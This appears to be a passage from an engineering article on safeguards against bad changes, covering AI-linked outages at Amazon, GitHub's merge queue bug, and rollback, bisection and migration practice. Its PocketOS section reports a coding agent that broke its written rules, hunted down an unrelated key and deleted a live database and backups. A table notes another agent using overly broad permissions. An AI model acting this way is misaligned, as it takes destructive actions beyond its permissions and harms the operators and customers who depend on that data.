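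The employee spoke of "outages" because the Financial Times had reported a second one involving an AI tool. Amazon says it is "entirely false" that a second event affected AWS. But according to the newspaper's later report, *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, Amazon had also said that the second incident did not affect a "customer facing AWS service". Both statements can be true if an internal system outside AWS failed.

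Amazon has since required peer review for production access, so the review gate covers direct actions as well as code. The Stack notes that Amazon didn't specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access by an agent.

In April 2026 there was a worse failure at PocketOS, a small company whose software handles reservations, payments and vehicle tracking for car rental businesses. Its founder, Crane, describes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* how an agent in the Cursor code editor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database and its backups in nine seconds. The agent was doing a routine task in *staging*, a rehearsal copy of the service, when its login details didn't match. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. It searched for a key that would let it do so and found one in an unrelated file.

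Someone had created that key to manage web addresses, but Railway's system also accepted it for deleting live data, without asking for confirmation. Railway kept the backups in the same volume as the data, so the deletion removed them too. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage. Railway later recovered the data and added a delay to deletions, according to Particle.news' *AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*.

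The only safeguard on the agent's side was a set of written rules against destructive actions, which it broke. Crane published the agent's "written confession" to breaking them. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* rightly advises caution about details that come from the chatbot. But the deletion and the reach of the key are known without the confession, and they are enough to explain the loss.

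Automation can do this kind of damage without a language model. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* also covers a 15-hour AWS outage in October 2025 that disrupted Snapchat, Fortnite and the payment app Venmo. Amazon blamed that outage on a bug in its automation software.

The useful safeguards for direct actions are therefore mostly old ones, and they don't require anyone to predict what the agent will try. An agent should have its own login, with only the permissions its task needs, and keys on staging machines should not give access to live data. Deletions should take effect after a delay, and backups should be in an account that the agent can't reach.

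### Amazon's retail outages and the disputed approval rule

Amazon's shopping site had four high-severity incidents in one week of March 2026. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes a six-hour failure that kept customers from checking out or seeing prices. According to *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026), more than 22,000 users reported problems, which Amazon attributed to "a software code deployment".

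The role of AI in the outages is disputed. The Financial Times saw two versions of a document that Amazon had prepared for a meeting about them. Only the first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back to the third quarter of 2025. The newspaper also reported that Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge, planned to require senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. CNBC, which also obtained internal documents, reported that Treadwell wanted "controlled friction" in releases to the most critical parts of the shop.

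Amazon rejects most of this. It says the incidents were unrelated, none involved AI-written code, and only one involved an AI tool. In that case, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The company also says the meeting was a routine weekly one and denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers who work with AI.

Part of the reporting could be true even if these denials are accurate. Amazon's statement covers the incidents of about a week, while the deleted line concerned a pattern over several months. "AI-assisted changes" is also broader than AI-written code, since it can include an engineer's own edit based on an agent's advice. But the line came from a draft, and someone may have deleted it because it was wrong.

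The approval rule may have been a proposal that Amazon dropped, or part of a wider tightening of checks. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* describes a temporary tightening after the incidents. If that applied to all code, Amazon could truthfully deny having a rule specific to AI even though its engineers faced stricter checks on AI-assisted work. The public evidence doesn't show which explanation is right.

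Amazon also describes the cause of the wiki incident as "unrelated to AI", which is hard to reconcile with its own description of an engineer acting on an AI tool's bad advice. Its more useful explanation is that its systems let one team's mistake affect more than it should have. A person made the final decision here. A second engineer might not have helped either, if they had checked the advice against the same old page.

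### A fault in the merge queue itself

On 23 April 2026, a bug in GitHub's merge queue began removing customers' finished work from their shared code. GitHub (2026) counts 2,092 affected pull requests in 658 repositories. The bug occurred when a queue processed several pull requests as a group and used "squash merging", which turns each pull request into a single commit. Later merges then silently reverted earlier ones.

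The fault was in a *three-way merge*, in which software compares two versions of a file with the version they both came from, the base. Suppose one pull request corrects line 10 of the invoice program and the next one corrects line 50. The second author's copy still has the old line 10. The right base has the old line 10 too, so the comparison shows that the second author didn't change it, and the software keeps the first correction. If the software mistakenly uses a base that already contains the first correction, it treats the old line 10 as the second author's edit and restores it.

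A feature flag should have kept GitHub's new code switched off, but according to *The Silent Merge Queue Corruption That Hit 658 GitHub Repos*, the flag did not cover squash merges. No automated check compared the merged result with what people had approved. The corruption lasted from 16:05 to 19:38 UTC and affected about ten pull requests a minute. GitHub learned of it from customers' complaints.

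Customers' own gates couldn't help much, because each pull request had already passed its tests and been approved. Rerunning the tests after the merge could also miss the loss. If the first pull request added a correction and a test for it, the faulty merge removed both, and the remaining tests still passed. A better check compares the lines each merge changed with those in the approved pull request.

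The Stack reports that teams had to work out which code had disappeared and restore it by hand. An executive at the drone company Zipline complained that GitHub had not helped the company find the affected changes. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* links GitHub's wider reliability problems to the load from AI, but there is no sign that an agent wrote the faulty merge code.

Vercel's redirects incident is a simpler case of bad merged code, since the gate worked as designed and the human reviewer missed the fault.

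| Incident | Route to customers | Safeguard in place | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kiro, December 2025 | Direct action by an agent | Approval by two people | The agent had its operator's overly broad permissions |
| Amazon's shop, March 2026, the AI-linked incident | Engineer following an agent's advice | The engineer's judgement | The advice came from an outdated page |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Direct action by an agent | Written rules for the agent | Railway accepted the agent's key without confirmation |
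| GitHub, April 2026 | Released code | Feature flag | The flag didn't cover squash merges |
| Vercel's trial | Merged code | HIGH label and human review | The reviewer approved the change |

Skipping human code review didn't clearly cause any of these failures. That is weak evidence that skipping it is safe, because companies choose which incidents to explain publicly, and most of their explanations are short.

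### What a survey of outages can show

*AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports a survey in which 81% of 300 engineering leaders said they had seen a production incident or outage linked to AI coding tools within six months. The research firm Coleman Parkes ran the survey for Undo (*Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates*, InfoQ, 2026). Undo sells debugging tools, so it benefits from alarming results.

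The question also tends to produce high numbers, because a single linked incident was enough for a yes and the respondents worked at large companies with complex, critical systems, where incidents are common. If a company had ten incidents, each with a 15% chance of some link to AI, the chance of at least one link would be about 80% (1 − 0.85¹⁰ ≈ 0.80). As agents write more of the code, more incidents will have such a link even if their code is no worse than people's. The survey didn't compare these incidents with incidents in human-written code, and it didn't separate reviewed changes from unreviewed ones.

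The respondents also estimated, from impression rather than measurement, that 35% of AI-generated code reaches production before their teams fully understand it. A team that doesn't understand a change will take longer to repair it.

### Limiting the damage of a bad change

The merge queue is one of several mechanisms that limit how far a bad change can spread. It tests each change together with the newest shared code. At 30,000 merges a day, a change arrives about every three seconds. If the tests take ten minutes, a queue that handles one change at a time can process only 144 a day. It therefore has to run many tests in parallel or test changes in groups of about 208. If one change in 1,000 fails, about 19% of those groups fail, and the queue has to split them to find the failing change.

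After the merge, a feature flag gives the team the most precise control, because they can switch off one faulty feature and leave hundreds of other changes in service. This works only if the old code still runs and the flag covers every path to the new code, which GitHub's flag did not. Engineers should therefore also test the code with the flag off, since nobody may look at that state again until an emergency.

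In a *gradual release*, a new build goes to a small share of users first, while software compares its failures with those of the old build. Suppose a service receives a million requests a day, 0.1% of which normally fail, and a bad change doubles that rate. If the new build handles 1% of requests for a day, it should produce about 10 failures if it is sound and 20 if it is faulty. An *automatic rollback* that returns users to the old build at 17 failures would stop a faulty build 78% of the time and a sound one about 3%.

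An hour would be far too short, because the team would expect less than one failure from either build. Sending 10% of requests to the new build would give the same evidence in under two and a half hours, but about as many customers would encounter the fault before the rollback. Gradual release also works best for faults that cause errors, because an invoice with the wrong month counts as a successful request unless somebody checks the month.

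Fast merging makes a bad change harder to undo. A team that merges 30,000 changes a day and releases every hour puts an average of 1,250 changes into each build. Rolling back a build to remove one bad change also removes the other 1,249, and the bad change returns with the next build unless somebody finds and reverts it. The team can pause releases during the search, but more changes then accumulate for the next release.

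*Volume caps* limit the damage a fault can do before anyone notices it. Under Meta's caps of 10 to 2,000 diffs a day for each runbook, a fault that stays hidden for three days can affect at most 30 changes at the lowest cap and 6,000 at the highest. A new runbook should start near the lowest cap, because the team knows least about it then.

A *stopping threshold*, like those in Vercel's experiment, pauses all automatic acceptance when too many changes go wrong. Suppose engineers normally revert four changes in 1,000, and the gate stops accepting changes when they revert ten or more of the last 1,000. In any one batch of 1,000, the gate would stop by chance about 0.8% of the time. If the true revert rate tripled, it would stop about 76% of the time. The team should set the threshold in advance and have software enforce it, because people can usually find a plausible reason to continue after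 a bad week. The count must also include fixes and rollbacks, or a team that rarely reverts will never reach the limit.

### Finding a fault three days later

Some faults get past all of this. At 30,000 changes a day, which is close to Anthropic's peak, a fault that customers report after three days could come from any of 90,000 changes. An engineer can find it by *bisection*, which Git automates. The engineer tests the version in the middle of the range. If the fault is present, the bad change is in the earlier half, and otherwise it is in the later half. Each test halves the number of candidates, so the search needs

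log₂(90,000) ≈ 16.5, or 17 tests.

If building and testing a version takes ten minutes, the search takes less than three hours. With 20 machines testing 20 versions at once, it takes four rounds, or about 40 minutes. Detecting the fault after one day would have left 30,000 candidates and required 15 tests, run one at a time, so the two extra days add very little time to the search itself.

This assumes the fault appears in every run. If it appears in only half of them, a bad version can pass its test, and one false pass sends the search into the wrong half of the remaining changes. With one run per version, the search would find the right change less than 1% of the time (0.75¹⁷ ≈ 0.0075). Running each version up to ten times, stopping at the first failure, raises this to about 99% but takes about 100 runs instead of 17.

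Bisection also requires that old versions still build, which is one practical reason to keep lock files and container hashes. It assumes that a single change introduced the fault and that every later version still has it. If two changes each cause the same symptom, or one change broke the program and another briefly hid the problem, a pass or a failure no longer shows which half of the remaining changes to search. If the fault came from an agent acting directly on the live system, none of the 90,000 changes caused it, so the engineer should first run the current code in a clean environment to see whether the fault is in the code.

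An audit trail can shorten the search. If the trail shows that only 200 of the changes touched the invoice program, a binary search can find the faulty change in eight tests, provided it is among those 200.

The main harm from late detection occurred during the three days before the fault was found, when customers received wrong invoices and engineers and agents built on the faulty code. If one in 10,000 later changes depends on that code, a fault from the start of the period has about nine dependent changes, which the team also has to repair or remove.

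### Anthropic's new source control

Searches like this also depend on fetching old versions quickly, which is difficult in a very large repository. At Anthropic, the history of the main branch takes up almost 100 GB, and a compressed working copy takes up more than 25 GB. The company's automated tests need about 25 million copies a day. Fetching each one in full would transfer more than 600 million GB a day.

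Anthropic describes source control, builds and automated tests as its new bottleneck now that agents write code quickly. A team of seven built a Git replacement named Scion and completed the migration in five months. InfoQ's *How Anthropic Redesigned Source Control for AI-Driven Development* (2026) explains that Scion moves repository operations from users' machines to central servers. Scion stores data under a hash of its contents, so identical files need only one copy, and keeps often-used data in several layers of fast storage.

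The drawback is that Scion doesn't work offline. A Scion engineer replied that Claude is by far the heaviest user and is always online. That addresses daily convenience but not recovery. An ordinary Git copy contains the project's history, so when the central service fails, engineers can still inspect old versions and restore lost work from their copies. Scion keeps less data on each machine, so a company depends more on its servers and their backups, and a failure there could also delay the repair of another failure.

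Much of Scion's design is older than coding agents. In *An outsider's perspective on Scion and Mononoke*, an engineer who writes as typesanitizer and works on source control at the data company Databricks argues that Anthropic copied parts of the design from Mononoke, Meta's open-source server, without clear credit at first. Anthropic has since updated its post with more on the projects it drew from. The overlap is reassuring for other companies because Meta had already used these techniques at large scale. Scion lets Anthropic merge more changes but doesn't help anyone notice a bad one sooner.

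### What a revert cannot restore

A revert restores code, but much of the damage from a bad release is outside the code. Deleted data can be restored only from a backup, and anything customers entered after the last backup is lost. PocketOS got its data back because Railway was able to recover it, which a company can't count on. Backups also need regular test restores, because a team that has never restored one doesn't know whether it works.

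Wrong data can be harder to repair than missing data. If the invoice program wrote the wrong month for three days, restoring Monday's database would also erase three days of correct payments. The team has to find the wrong records and correct them one by one or with a program, which is another change that could contain a fault. The company can't take back an email, a payment to a stranger's account or an invoice that another customer has downloaded. It can only apologise, refund the money or warn the people affected.

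*Migrations*, which change how a database stores its data, can make a rollback dangerous. Suppose an agent replaces the separate columns for first and last names with a single column for the full name. If the team then rolls back to the old program, that program tries to read two columns that no longer exist. Splitting the names again may not work, because "Maria del Carmen Ruiz" doesn't show where the first name ends.

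Engineers usually avoid this by spreading a migration over several releases. They first add the new column and have the program write to both versions. Then they copy over the old records, switch the program to reading the new column, and watch it for some time. They delete the old columns last, and until then the team can return to the previous program without losing names. A gate could approve the earlier steps automatically but send the deletion to a person, even if it is a one-line change with a low risk score.

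A change that other code depends on can in principle still be reverted, but doing so takes more work as time passes. Suppose an agent merged a faulty new function for calculating discounts, and nine later changes call it. Reverting only the function would break all nine, and reverting them too would remove working features, so the team will often repair the function instead. If customers' programs have come to rely on the function's behaviour, even a correct repair can break them.
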